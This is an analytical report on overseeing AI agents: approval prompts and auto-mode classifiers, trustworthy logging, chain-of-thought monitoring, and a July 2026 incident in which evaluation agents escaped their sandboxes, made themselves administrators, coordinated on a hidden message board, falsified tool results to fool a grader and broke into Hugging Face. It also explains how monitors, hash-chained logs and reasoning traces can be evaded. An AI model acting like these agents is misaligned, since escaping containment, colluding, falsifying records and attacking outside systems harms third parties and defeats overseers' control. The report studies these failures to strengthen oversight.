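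Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) got very different results in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of auto mode in April, before the changes that followed Apollo's trial. They wrote 128 requests for routine work on computer infrastructure. Each request made the user's aim clear but left some doubt about what the agent could touch, how far the effects could spread or how much risk was acceptable. The agents took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of those that exceeded what the user had authorised.

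Part of the problem was that edits inside the project folder skip the classifier. These made up 36.8% of the actions, so even a perfect classifier would have missed more than a third. Ji and colleagues' figures imply that about 36 of the 81 percentage points came from actions the classifier never judged and about 45 from actions it judged and approved.

Of the 160 actions it judged, the classifier blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised ones and 31.9% of the acceptable ones, so on these tasks it was no better than blocking actions at random.

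Ji and colleagues don't think their result contradicts the 17% that Anthropic reported for real overeager actions, because they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks. The main results look like this:

| Reviewer | What it had to catch | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | A clearly dangerous command in unfamiliar work | 86% |
| Auto mode | The same commands | 11% |
| Auto mode, after changes | Apollo's artificial attacks | 7% |
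| Auto mode, March 2026 | Real overeager actions by Claude | 17% |
| Auto mode, April 2026 | Unauthorised actions on ambiguous tasks | 81% |
| Yan's participants judging every action | Overreach by an everyday assistant | 40% |

The classifier does well on actions that are harmful on almost any reading of the request, such as stealing data or destroying a database, but badly on commands that could be right or wrong depending on what the user meant. An operator's overall miss rate therefore depends on what share of the dangerous actions are ambiguous. If a fifth are ambiguous, and the miss rates are 81% for those and 11% for the rest, auto mode misses 25% overall. If half are ambiguous, it misses 46%. The classifier has improved since April, so the current figures may be better, but ambiguity will remain a weakness for any reviewer that has to guess what the user wanted.

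Other commands are dangerous because they do more than they appear to. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two tasks in which auto mode allowed exactly what the user had requested. In one, the user asked the agent to deploy a project by running a particular tool, and the tool also overwrote a source file. In the other, a command for updating a database also deleted three of its tables. Both requests were unambiguous, but the reviewer needed to know what the program would do, as with the rebuild script in the test-repair example.

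*Shall We Approve?* addresses this by running the command in a sandbox first and giving the reviewing model a short report of the effects. In the database case, the report showed the file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was enough to justify blocking the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the part that the user needed. In tests, the typical report was under one kilobyte, and reviewing took about as long with it as without it. A trial run can't reveal everything, since a program may behave differently on a live system. But a person could read such a report too, and would probably learn more from it than from the name of a script.

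### Testing experts on their own systems

One would expect operators to be better than software at catching dangerous actions that follow from their own ambiguous requests, because they know what they meant. Ji and colleagues tested only the classifier, and Anthropic tested people on commands where that knowledge could not help. A good experiment would have developers work on their own projects for weeks, with the dangerous commands mixed into their usual prompts.

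The researchers could borrow Anthropic's technique of changing only the text of a prompt, with a harness that discards the command whatever the developer answers. They should plant three kinds of command: those that are plainly destructive, those that go beyond what the developer meant, and those that hide the damage in a script. Developers would write down the purpose and limits of each task beforehand, so that a colleague who knows the system could later judge which commands went too far. They would agree at the start to some unannounced tests but learn the details only at the end, because a developer who discovers a planted command early will read later prompts more carefully.

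Researchers should randomly assign developers either to answer every approval prompt or to see only what a monitor passes on. Random assignment would avoid a problem with Anthropic's session data, where careful people working on risky systems may have chosen manual approval. The researchers could also give the same commands to the monitor alone, and count how often the monitor and each group of developers refuse harmless ones.

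The danger also has to be rare. If one prompt in every 200 contains a planted command, a developer who answers 50 prompts a day would see about five planted commands in four weeks. Roughly 100 commands of each kind per group would usually be enough to distinguish a catch rate of 14% from one of 30%. Reaching that number would take about 60 developers per group for a month, and somewhat more in practice because one person's answers tend to be similar.

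A further comparison could test what the prompt shows, following the design of *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026). In that study, 80 volunteers each made 12 approval decisions using one of four interfaces. The simplest was a conventional prompt, and another added the details of the action. The last two contained identical facts about the policy and the agent's earlier steps, but one listed them by time and the other organised them around their combined consequences. Any difference in results between those two would be due to presentation, which matters because it is much easier to change a harness's prompts than a company's developers.

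If experts catch most commands that go beyond what they intended but miss plainly destructive ones, a harness should leave destructive commands to the monitor and interrupt people only to ask what they intended. If experts miss both kinds, even on their own systems and with a clear description of the effects, approval prompts will be hard to defend as a safety measure.

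## Does the record show what the system did?

The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment could not tell from the screen that the dangerous command was never going to run. A faulty or compromised harness could also display a harmless command while a dangerous one runs. Operators at a terminal never observe the machine directly. They read a report produced by software, so a system that can alter the software can alter the report.

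### Trusting the software that reports

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, made the classic version of this argument in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Programmers write a program as readable text, called source code, and a compiler translates it into instructions that the machine can run. Thompson described a compiler with two alterations. The first added a secret way in when the compiler translated the program that checks passwords. The second added both alterations when it translated a new version of the compiler. Thompson could then delete the alterations from the source code and they would still survive in each later version, even though someone who read all the source code of both programs would find nothing wrong.

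He concluded that people can't fully trust code unless they wrote all of it themselves, and warned that the same trick could work at lower levels, down to the hardware. Operators face a simpler form of this problem. Someone who doubts the harness's transcript may open another program to check it, but that program usually runs on the same machine under the same account. An agent that has taken over the account may have altered both the transcript and the program.

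Taken literally, Thompson's argument would rule out trusting any computer. In 2005 the computer scientist David A. Wheeler described a practical test. The tester translates the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to translate the same source code again. Under the right conditions, if nobody has tampered with the suspect compiler, it will match the final program exactly. To pass the test, an attacker would need to have altered both compilers in compatible ways. Comparing the compiler with something the attacker didn't control can therefore reveal an alteration that reading the source code more carefully would never have found.

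### Three requirements from 1972

James Anderson had already set out what a trustworthy control would need in a 1972 study for the US Air Force. He described a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another resource. It must be impossible to tamper with, it must always be invoked, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. A reference monitor decides whether an action may happen, whereas a log only records it, but people can trust a record under much the same conditions. The records an operator normally has do poorly:

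| | Can the agent alter it? | Does it cover every action? | Can people verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal display | Yes, if the agent can change the harness | No, a script's child processes may not appear | Hardly, since it depends on the harness and the operating system |
| Transcript on the same machine | Yes, if the agent's account can write to the file | No, only what the harness records | Hardly, for the same reason |
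| Log on another machine | Not after an entry arrives, if the agent has no access there | Only what the harness sends | The program that stores entries, perhaps, but not the harness |

Moving the log to another machine protects entries that have already arrived there, but it doesn't help if the harness never reported an action or reported it wrongly.

A component that every action must pass through does better on the second requirement. If all of a company's outgoing email must go through one gateway, the gateway can record each message, whatever the agent's own log contains. The third requirement is easy to neglect. Before July 2026, for example, OpenAI relied on a third-party product to give agents controlled access to software packages, and the product contained flaws that OpenAI had not found.

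### What practitioners can see

People who use agents at work seem to notice these gaps. Salerno and colleagues interviewed their 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others. Almost half of the interviewees said they understood agents' behaviour only partly or not at all. One understood "only observable things", such as the agent's output, and another knew the principles of machine learning but not what the coding tool was doing in the background.

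Survey respondents were more confident, and 73.0% claimed full understanding. Yet 62.6% doubted that agents had always done what they claimed, so at least 41 of the 115 respondents must have given both answers. These answers can be consistent if people understand the finished code well but can't confirm how the agent produced it.

About 74% of respondents reviewed the agent's changes by hand, 67.0% looked at its reasoning, logs or sequence of steps, and 39.1% used another tool or agent to check the work. These checks depend heavily on what the tool displays. One interviewee grew suspicious whenever an agent reported doing something but didn't show the changes. Another saw the reasoning disappear when the final answer arrived. A third found individual permission requests clear, but lost track of what the agent was doing after bypassing them.

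Visibility was worst when an agent started other agents. One interviewee said of these sub-agents' actions and instructions, "honestly, you can't really perceive that". Refusing requests could also make an agent harder to follow. After one practitioner refused several, the agent stopped asking and carried on, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals.

In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.9% of respondents wanted a lasting record or audit log, and 45.8% wanted to see what the agent had accessed. The researchers recruited volunteers through contacts and social media, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general. The answers also show what people want to see, but not whether they could trust it. For example, an audit log written by the harness would satisfy many of these requests without giving anyone a way to check its accuracy.

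### Altered passages in the July transcripts

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the July 2026 incident using about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI supplied. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained passages in which the recorded tool call or its result did not match what had happened.

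The altered passages that Wijk and colleagues found were all small and obvious. In one, a harmless test command returned a different word from the one it should have printed. The agents wanted to fool an automated grader, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts for signs of cheating. The researchers found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to hide anything from people.

In its technical report, OpenAI agrees that models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with outputs and logs. But it says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool trajectories affected the logs its graders or monitors "ultimately see".

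Both statements can be true if OpenAI meant that no agent rewrote a stored log. Wijk and colleagues found no case of that either. Some agents edited log files they could reach, but OpenAI recorded the transcripts through a separate mechanism, so the edits did not affect them. However, if a false result enters the log as it is being written, the log will be wrong even if no one alters it afterward.

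They can also both be true if OpenAI meant that no grader or monitor was misled. That claim would be accurate but not very reassuring, because OpenAI had not set up a grader to read transcripts in this evaluation, and its chain-of-thought monitoring did not yet cover such work.

The accounts conflict if OpenAI meant that the logs contained no false tool results. Wijk and colleagues think that any grading model would have read transcripts like those they received. If OpenAI's monitors also read such transcripts, some of what they read would have been false. OpenAI wrote of attempts "that we observed", so it may have missed these cases or not counted them. The investigators found the altered calls only during their last visit, on 15 and 16 August, and both reports came out on 26 August. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before then, and checking its claims was outside their agreed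 scope.

The first explanation doesn't quite fit, because OpenAI's wording refers to tool trajectories as well as stored files. Unless OpenAI says which logs it meant, the 96 specific cases deserve more weight than its general assurance. These cases are still weak evidence that agents could hide a large operation. Wijk and colleagues looked for subtler alterations and found none. They acknowledge that very good tampering might be invisible in a transcript, but they would expect to have also seen some moderately skilled attempts.

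The true share is probably somewhat higher than 7%, because the automated search missed some known cases. The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, to read most of the material. They found no sign that it lied to them, but aren't confident they would have noticed.

Missing passages caused as much trouble as false ones. OpenAI first supplied about 285 selected transcripts, which covered only around 30% of the agents' relevant activity. The investigators could not have learned this from any individual transcript. They found the gap by taking messages between agents from a separate dataset and searching the transcripts for the action that sent each one. When they repeated the test on a larger set of transcripts, they located the exact action for 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages and identified the likely agent for six more. They concluded that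 these transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the message activity, an estimate they could make only because they had a separate record of the messages.

### The chain of thought as evidence

The agents' reasoning also helped expose the altered passages, because some agents wrote that their test had worked. OpenAI describes the models as "highly explicit" about these attempts. Agents that worked hard to falsify the record of their actions made little effort to falsify their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why. One possibility is that OpenAI tries not to train models on their chains of thought, so the agents had no habit of treating them as something a grader would judge.

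An admission of this kind is strong evidence, since an agent has little reason to invent a plan to cheat. The absence of an admission is much weaker evidence that an agent had no such plan. A search for stated intentions would miss any agents that had similar aims but didn't write them down, and the July transcripts can't show how many there were.

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer, and monitorable if a reader can use it to predict or detect the behaviour that matters. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues in its title that evidence for one cannot replace evidence for the other. In the test-repair example, an agent might write a confused account of why the test failed but still mention that the script sends files to an outside address, which a monitor could act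 on. Another agent might describe the repair accurately and omit the outside address.

The gap between a model's stated reasoning and its behaviour is well established. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Someone reading only the explanations would have found them plausible and not known that the pattern had influenced the answers.

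In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor. This matters because OpenAI's plan for supervising Astra relies on monitoring whole trajectories, including the reasoning. Researchers can measure how easy reasoning is to monitor by changing a task in a way known to affect the model's behaviour, then checking how often a second model can detect the effect from the chain of thought. Even a modest fall in that rate can greatly increase the number of missed cases. In a hypothetical example, a monitor that went from catching 90% of cases to catching 80% would miss twice as many.

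Discussion outside OpenAI has focused on Astra's design. Fortune reported in September that safety experts thought its novelty could make future agents harder to monitor, and the AI writer Sebastian Raschka discussed the model together with looped transformers. An ordinary language model passes its internal state through a fixed series of layers to produce each word or part of a word. A looped model can pass that state through the same layers several times first, so it can do more computation before writing anything. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) examines the problem this creates for monitors.

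Suppose a user asks a model where the designer of a certain bridge was born. A model that has to reason in writing will name the designer before giving the birthplace, but one that can do both steps internally may write only the birthplace. The record then won't show the first step, even if it was mistaken or improper. In September, the researcher Neel Nanda published a post about the model Astra titled *Astra can do a concerning amount with no chain of thought*. Another post, possibly by someone else, described Astra's ability to do this kind of multi-step reasoning.

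A different explanation is that training can shorten the reasoning. In a 2025 evaluation, OpenAI found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, and Bryce Little argues in a 2026 paper that penalising length makes them harder to monitor. Shorter reasoning costs less to run, so developers have a commercial reason to penalise length.

Training can also change what a model writes in its chain of thought. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that strongly penalising a model for stating its intention to cheat could teach it to hide the intention and keep cheating. Using the chain of thought to correct a model can therefore make it unreliable as evidence. Developers can avoid this pressure by keeping the monitor's verdicts out of training, but that would not restore reasoning that the model no longer needs to write down. *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra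 world* (2026) proposes redesigning the system by dividing it into compartments.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes skipped or cut short their review of the model's reasoning because of time, tiredness or the amount of text. A coding tool may also display less than the model's full chain of thought. A monitor with access to the original text has an advantage over a person at the terminal, but both depend on the model writing down what matters.

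### How a hash-chained log works

People who want a trustworthy record often propose a log that reveals later changes. The usual method relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and in practice nobody can find two texts with the same code. In a hash-chained log, each entry's code also depends on the code before it:

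h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here H is the hash function, h(i) is the code for entry i, and h(0) is an agreed starting value. The table shows a three-entry log of the test repair. The codes are invented and much shorter than real ones. In the altered version, someone has changed the second entry to hide that the script ran.

| | Original entry | Original code | Altered entry | Recalculated code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
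| 1 | Run the tests | 7c1e | Run the tests | 7c1e |
| 2 | Run the rebuild script | b204 | Read the rebuild script | e85d |
| 3 | Run the tests again | 93fa | Run the tests again | 41c7 |

If the intruder changes only the words, a checker who recalculates the second code gets e85d, finds b204 in the log, and knows something is wrong. If the intruder also replaces b204 with e85d, the third code is wrong because it was calculated from b204. It should now be 41c7, even though the text of the third entry is unchanged.

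The intruder can replace that code too, making the whole chain consistent again, so recalculating it reveals nothing. Only someone who kept a copy of the original latest code, 93fa, can see that the log now ends differently. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for authorising agents' actions, acknowledges that a privileged user could rewrite the system's entire log undetected if no such copy exists. Each log entry is stored with a sequence number, the previous hash and the current hash, and operators can copy the latest hash to outside storage. The copy also exposes the deletion of the last few entries, which recalculation would miss because the remaining chain is still consistent.

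The copy has to be stored where the agent can't change it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) mentions trusted timestamping services and public transparency logs as options, and notes that a log run by the operator's own organisation still requires outsiders to trust the operator. How often the system makes the copy also matters. If it stores the latest hash elsewhere once an hour and an agent makes ten tool calls a minute, an intruder could rewrite up to 600 recent entries before the next copy.

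Even with perfect storage, the chain protects only what the harness writes to it. If the harness never logs the rebuild script, the log will have two entries, both with valid codes. If the harness writes the false entry "Read the rebuild script" from the start, that entry gets a valid code like any other.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, showed this with a real coding harness. They added a hash chain to the harness's record, then made the harness write false entries. In 14 runs it left out something the model had written, and in 14 others it added an invented sentence. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

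### A record the harness does not write

Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none whose record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Language models did most of this review, so individual verdicts may be wrong, but two models from different companies agreed on 15 of the 16.

A record can mislead even when no one has tampered with it. SWE-agent, a popular harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected them all and saved neither the model's message nor the rejection. This or something similar happened in 19 of 28 runs with one model, yet every saved record looked complete.

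Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal whether a record has been altered. Dai and colleagues changed one passage in each of 115 records and tried to make the changes hard to spot. A panel of people detected 37% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 10% of the untouched records. One model detected 49% and wrongly flagged 5%. Another detected 85%, but only by flagging 42% of the untouched records too.

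The researchers then kept a second record, outside the harness, of the harness's exchanges with the model and the processes that ran. A program checked each record for events missing from the other. In a test whose rules the researchers had fixed in advance, it detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The method applies the idea behind Wheeler's compiler test to logs. It has a similar limit, because the second record must be accurate and out of the agent's reach.

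*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented case in which a company claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's log has a valid hash chain and contains three emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway recorded four. People also use the agent's account, so an auditor can't tell who sent the fourth email. Giving each agent its own account would have shown whether the agent sent it.

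Zhao also points out that such claims are easier to disprove than to prove. If the list of approvals is complete, one unapproved email from the agent refutes the company's claim. But a thousand properly approved emails don't prove it if the agent could have sent another by an unrecorded route. And an approval in the agent's own log doesn't show what the approver understood; it may show only that someone using an account clicked a button.

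Operating systems and networks can provide this second record without any cooperation from the harness. Suppose the rebuild script starts a program that reads customer files and sends them to an outside address. The usual records would contain roughly the following:

| | Harness transcript | Operating system record | Network record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent ran the script | Yes | Yes | No |
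| The script started another program | Not necessarily | Yes | No |
| That program read customer files | Not necessarily | Yes | No |
| Data went to an outside address | Not necessarily | The program and the address | The address, time and amount |
| The reason for running the script | The agent's stated reason | No | No |

Of the three, only the operating system record would reliably show a program deleting local files. But this record is created on the machine the agent is using, so an agent that gains administrator rights may be able to turn off the recording or change it. The system should therefore send entries to another machine immediately, so that an abrupt gap in them is a warning of possible tampering.

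Engineers can avoid this weakness for network traffic by recording it on a separate firewall. But the firewall can't record activity that stays on the agent's machine, and encryption usually hides the contents of what leaves. Traffic to a service the agent is allowed to use may look ordinary even when its purpose is not ordinary. The record is also complete only if all traffic leaving the machine has to pass through the firewall.

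After the July incident, OpenAI began deploying sensors on individual machines to detect suspicious behaviour, such as a program gaining extra privileges. On the network, it is adding detection of unusual volumes of traffic and of data leaving the company. It is also setting a common minimum for recording network activity and changes to account permissions across its research systems, where coverage had been uneven.

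A second record loses much of its value if the agents can access it. Wijk and colleagues checked the transcripts against message data that OpenAI collected from one of its services on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the systems running that service. The investigators think it unlikely that agents changed the messages in any important way, but they could not rule it out.

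## Does a warning lead anyone to stop the system in time?

An accurate record can prevent harm only if someone reads it, understands it and has the authority to act. Before the Hugging Face break-in, people at OpenAI noticed forbidden activity by the agents in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. Only the third warning is known to have led anyone to halt the tests, which resumed two days later.

### Three warnings before the break-in

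OpenAI's technical report dates the first message between agents to 12 May, during training. An agent that lacked a file left a note in an internal service that supplied agents with software packages, asking others to upload the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, which turned the service into a message board. By 26 May, agents had also used the service to reach the internet.

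Around that date, about six weeks before the intrusion, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. The team could therefore already see agents coordinating and getting out of their sandboxes. OpenAI's reports don't say who was on the team, whom it told, or whether it had the authority to halt a training run. OpenAI's summary of its findings says the company did not yet understand what the messages and the internet access meant for containment and alignment.

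On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about something scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym evaluation and correctly worked out that the agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. On-call staff still advised that nobody needed to stop the evaluation.

The responders seem to have missed the serious fact that agents had made themselves administrators of the package service the evening before. OpenAI reports evidence of this only from its next investigation. Two days after the decision to let the evaluation continue, agents ran their own commands on the service for the first time. Stopping the evaluation on 27 June would have been fairly easy, since the responders knew it was the one responsible.

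Late on 4 July, the agents used the package service so heavily that it crashed. An alert followed on 5 July, and responders trying to restore the service found an unauthorised administrator account. They opened a security incident, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was running about five and a half hours after they opened the incident. OpenAI could evidently act fast once staff recognised a security problem. But staff looked again only after an outage, and agents that had used the service less heavily might have kept their access for longer.

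OpenAI restarted the evaluations on 7 July. According to the technical report, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message board or see why the agents' communication mattered. But responders had identified the board eight days before the second alert, and another team had seen it in May.

Responders also closed the weakness in the package service that had given agents administrator rights, but they did not change the agents. The model that later drove the attack had trained while the message board existed, and OpenAI's later review found that training had rewarded this kind of unauthorised communication. The model returned to the same difficult tasks with its behaviour unchanged. On 8 July, within about a day of the restart, agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board.

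### The intrusion and its discovery

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these evaluations and meant each to work alone. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 of them used the new message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July, and that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

That averages roughly 550 messages and files an hour, or one every six or seven seconds. A person who needed ten seconds for each would have fallen behind and taken over 190 hours to read them all. Watching a single agent in a terminal would not have helped much either, because the agents divided the work among themselves. But one message offering stolen credentials would have been enough to raise the alarm, if any person or monitor had been reading.

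OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not cover these evaluations. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, as saying that analysing agents' logs "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring". The criticism seems fair, since OpenAI had stored the transcripts and already monitored other work in this way.

The agents entered Hugging Face's systems early on 11 July. In under 13 hours they went from running commands on one part of its infrastructure to having administrator-level access across several computing clusters. Activity fell over 12 and 13 July. Wijk and colleagues link the fall to the end of many runs, including those of all the coordinators they identified, and to the attack having yielded little that helped the agents fool the evaluation's scorer. Hugging Face was also replacing stolen credentials as part of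 its response. Nobody at OpenAI knew about the intrusion, so OpenAI did not stop it.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Forlini reports that OpenAI apparently learned of the intrusion only from this disclosure.

The alert that led to the discovery came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when a security tool detected unusual account activity. It concerned a different attack, as agents had turned to attacking OpenAI's own research systems. Staff began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took full control of a machine.

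On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials and found an OpenAI address in its own investigation. The two companies compared their findings and established the connection, and OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

The delays depend on where one starts counting:

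| Starting point | What OpenAI staff did at the time | Days until 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May: a team sees messages and internet access | No known stop | 55 |
| 27 June: first security alert | Advised against stopping the evaluation | 23 |
| 5 July: second alert | Rebuilt the package service and restarted the tests on 7 July | 15 |
| 11 July: the intrusion begins | Nothing, since nobody knew | 9 |
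| 16 July: Hugging Face discloses it | Asked whether OpenAI's data was safe | 4 |

Staff had less time to prevent the intrusion: 46 days after the first observation, 14 after the first alert and 6 after the second.

Stopping the agents completely took longer than finding them. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving this family of models was shut down. But on 29 July they shut down another version they had overlooked because it handled little traffic. Killing a process in a terminal can leave its child processes running, and a company with thousands of runs has the same problem on a larger scale.

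### Were the signals clear only in hindsight?

OpenAI replies that the warnings are easier to recognise now. Its technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. Its summary, published the same day, says they "should have", which is a much clearer admission. OpenAI also acknowledges that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early signs contributed to the incident.

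The messages the team saw in May are easier to recognise as a warning in hindsight, which is a reasonable defence of the team. Models in training often look for shortcuts, and a note asking for a missing file doesn't look like the start of an attack on another company. The forbidden internet access was harder to dismiss, but the team may have seen many odd things that month that came to nothing.

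The same defence is weaker for 27 June, because responders had already worked out what the agents were doing. They knew that a test meant to keep agents apart was not doing so, and that the agents had found a path into the rest of the network, though they couldn't have known that the agents would attack Hugging Face two weeks later. The evaluation was supposed to measure what each agent could do alone, so it was also losing its scientific value, and stopping it would have been sensible even if safety had not been a concern.

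To judge the on-call staff fairly, we would also need to know how many similar alerts they were handling, but OpenAI's reports don't give the number. Their advice was an understandable mistake if this was one of 200 network scans they had investigated that month and the rest were harmless, but a bad mistake if it was one of three.

On 5 July the problem was mainly poor communication. The leaders making the decision had colleagues who could have told them about the message board but didn't. OpenAI suggests this was partly because agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and understanding it may take several specialist teams. A security engineer who finds an unauthorised administrator account will naturally look for the weakness that allowed it and close it, while an alignment researcher would be more likely to ask why the agents wanted the account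 and whether they would try again.

Written procedures did not solve this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from late May 2026, already had a section on detecting, triaging and investigating critical safety incidents, but such a procedure helps only after someone decides that an event counts as one.

Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues examined the agents' behaviour, but their agreed scope did not include how the company handled the warnings. An independent account of who knew what on 27 June and 5 July would be useful, because the lessons for other laboratories depend on it.

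### The thirty-minute rule

OpenAI changed its rules for responding to alerts after the incident. As OpenAI announced on 18 August, and as the technical report later explained in more detail, the system works like this:

1. When a monitor surfaces concerning activity, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes.
2. If the activity looks like a violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. The people it pages can end the experiment.
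3. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
4. OpenAI is building a further step that would terminate an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page within a short time.

OpenAI says its teams are "expected to pause" a flagged process if they can't confirm a false alarm, so a person still has to act. Some press accounts make this sound more automatic. For example, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* says the process halts immediately. OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe cases.

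The most important change is what happens when staff are unsure. In June, the evaluation continued because nobody was convinced that it had to stop. Under the new rule, it should stop unless staff are convinced that the alert is false. This makes sense when a pause is cheap compared with the harm it might prevent. If *p* is the chance that an alert is real, *H* the harm a pause would prevent and *C* the cost of pausing, then pausing is worthwhile when:

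*p* > *C* / *H*

Suppose a pause costs $100,000 in lost time and a break-in at another company costs $50 million. Pausing is then worthwhile if the alert has more than a 1 in 500 chance of being real. These figures are invented, but a responder who waits to be sure usually demands far too much evidence.

The rule could still fail. If severe alerts are usually false, responders may get used to dismissing them, as operators do with approval prompts. The research team may also want its experiment to finish, although the safety and security teams get the same alert. How strict "conclusively" is depends on what evidence OpenAI accepts and whether anyone later reviews the dismissals.

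The 30-minute rule alone also probably wouldn't have changed the decision on 27 June. It applies when staff can't establish that an alert is false, but in June they established that the alert was real and then judged it unimportant. OpenAI is addressing this separately by defining which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, including attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, both of which staff saw in May and June. The new protocol should also settle who can pause a run and who must approve restarting it, which matters because the restart on 7 July gave the agents another chance.

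The schedule may be too slow to prevent the first harm but fast enough to prevent most of the rest. At 04:35 UTC on 11 July, the agents uploaded the file that gave them access to Hugging Face's systems. They obtained their first secrets three minutes later, and by 05:04 they had posted stolen credentials to the message board. If a monitor had flagged the upload immediately and staff had then used both half-hours in full, the pause would have come at 05:35. By then, every agent on the board could have read the credentials. But the agents did not run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers until 16:07, more than ten hours later.

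Similarly, if staff had paused the evaluations within half an hour of the 19 July alert, the pause would have come by 12:33, over two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. But staff didn't yet know what to pause, because they connected the alert to ExploitGym only later. They might have been able to halt everything, but that would have been very disruptive. OpenAI is therefore developing tools that let responders find and stop evaluations by the kind of work, agent or task involved.

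### Would the new monitors have given a day's warning?

OpenAI claims that if its current chain-of-thought monitors had been running in July, they would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Nobody can rerun the incident, but readers can partly check the claim against the published timeline.

There was enough to detect. By the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's systems, at 04:38 on 11 July, agents had been reaching the internet for over 76 hours and using the new message board for over 60. They also wrote openly about what they were doing. One noted in its reasoning that it was attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential, and added, "This is arguably unauthorized." OpenAI's monitors look for this kind of statement.

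The number of agents also supports the claim, since more than 50 joined the message board within a few hours of the first message. A monitor that missed 90% of them would still have flagged about five, and responders needed only one good alert. But the misses might have had a common cause, in which case the monitor could have overlooked all of them.

However, for its reviews after the incident, OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to find the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. If the deployed monitors include those improvements, their success on the July transcripts is weak evidence of how they would have done in July. OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate for this test. If the monitors had wrongly paged staff about one agent in a thousand, 30,000 agents would have produced 30 false pages alongside the real ones.

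The first forbidden internet access came more than three days before the breach, so "more than a day" is also a surprisingly short warning if the monitors would have reacted to that access. OpenAI may just be cautious in its wording. Or the early activity may have been enough to raise only minor alerts, with the monitors paging someone only when the agents became more aggressive on 9 or 10 July.

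Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents hacked four services besides Hugging Face. At 08:30 on 9 July, about 44 hours before the Hugging Face breach, agents ran their own code in an application that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. A page sent 25 hours before the breach would have fit OpenAI's claim but come 19 hours too late for that customer.

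A page warns staff but does not stop the system. The responders on 27 June received one, traced it correctly and let the evaluation continue. OpenAI's claim is plausible with regard to detection, but it doesn't cover how quickly staff would have understood the alert or whether they would have stopped every affected run. Pausing only the agent that triggered the alert would have left the message board and hundreds of other agents in place.

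### The September incident

The first public test of the new arrangements came on 20 September, when a model in training got onto the internet and reached an outside chatbot. Diario TI reported that the alert took under 15 minutes and stopping the run took about two and a half hours.

Detection had improved greatly since July, when OpenAI received no alert until eight days after the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Stopping the run had improved less. If the monitor put the September alert in the most severe category, the rule called for a pause within about 45 minutes of the model's first contact with the internet, but the run continued for at least an hour and 45 minutes past that deadline. A lower category might explain the delay, but the most severe one seems intended for events like this, in which a model in training gets past its network limits.

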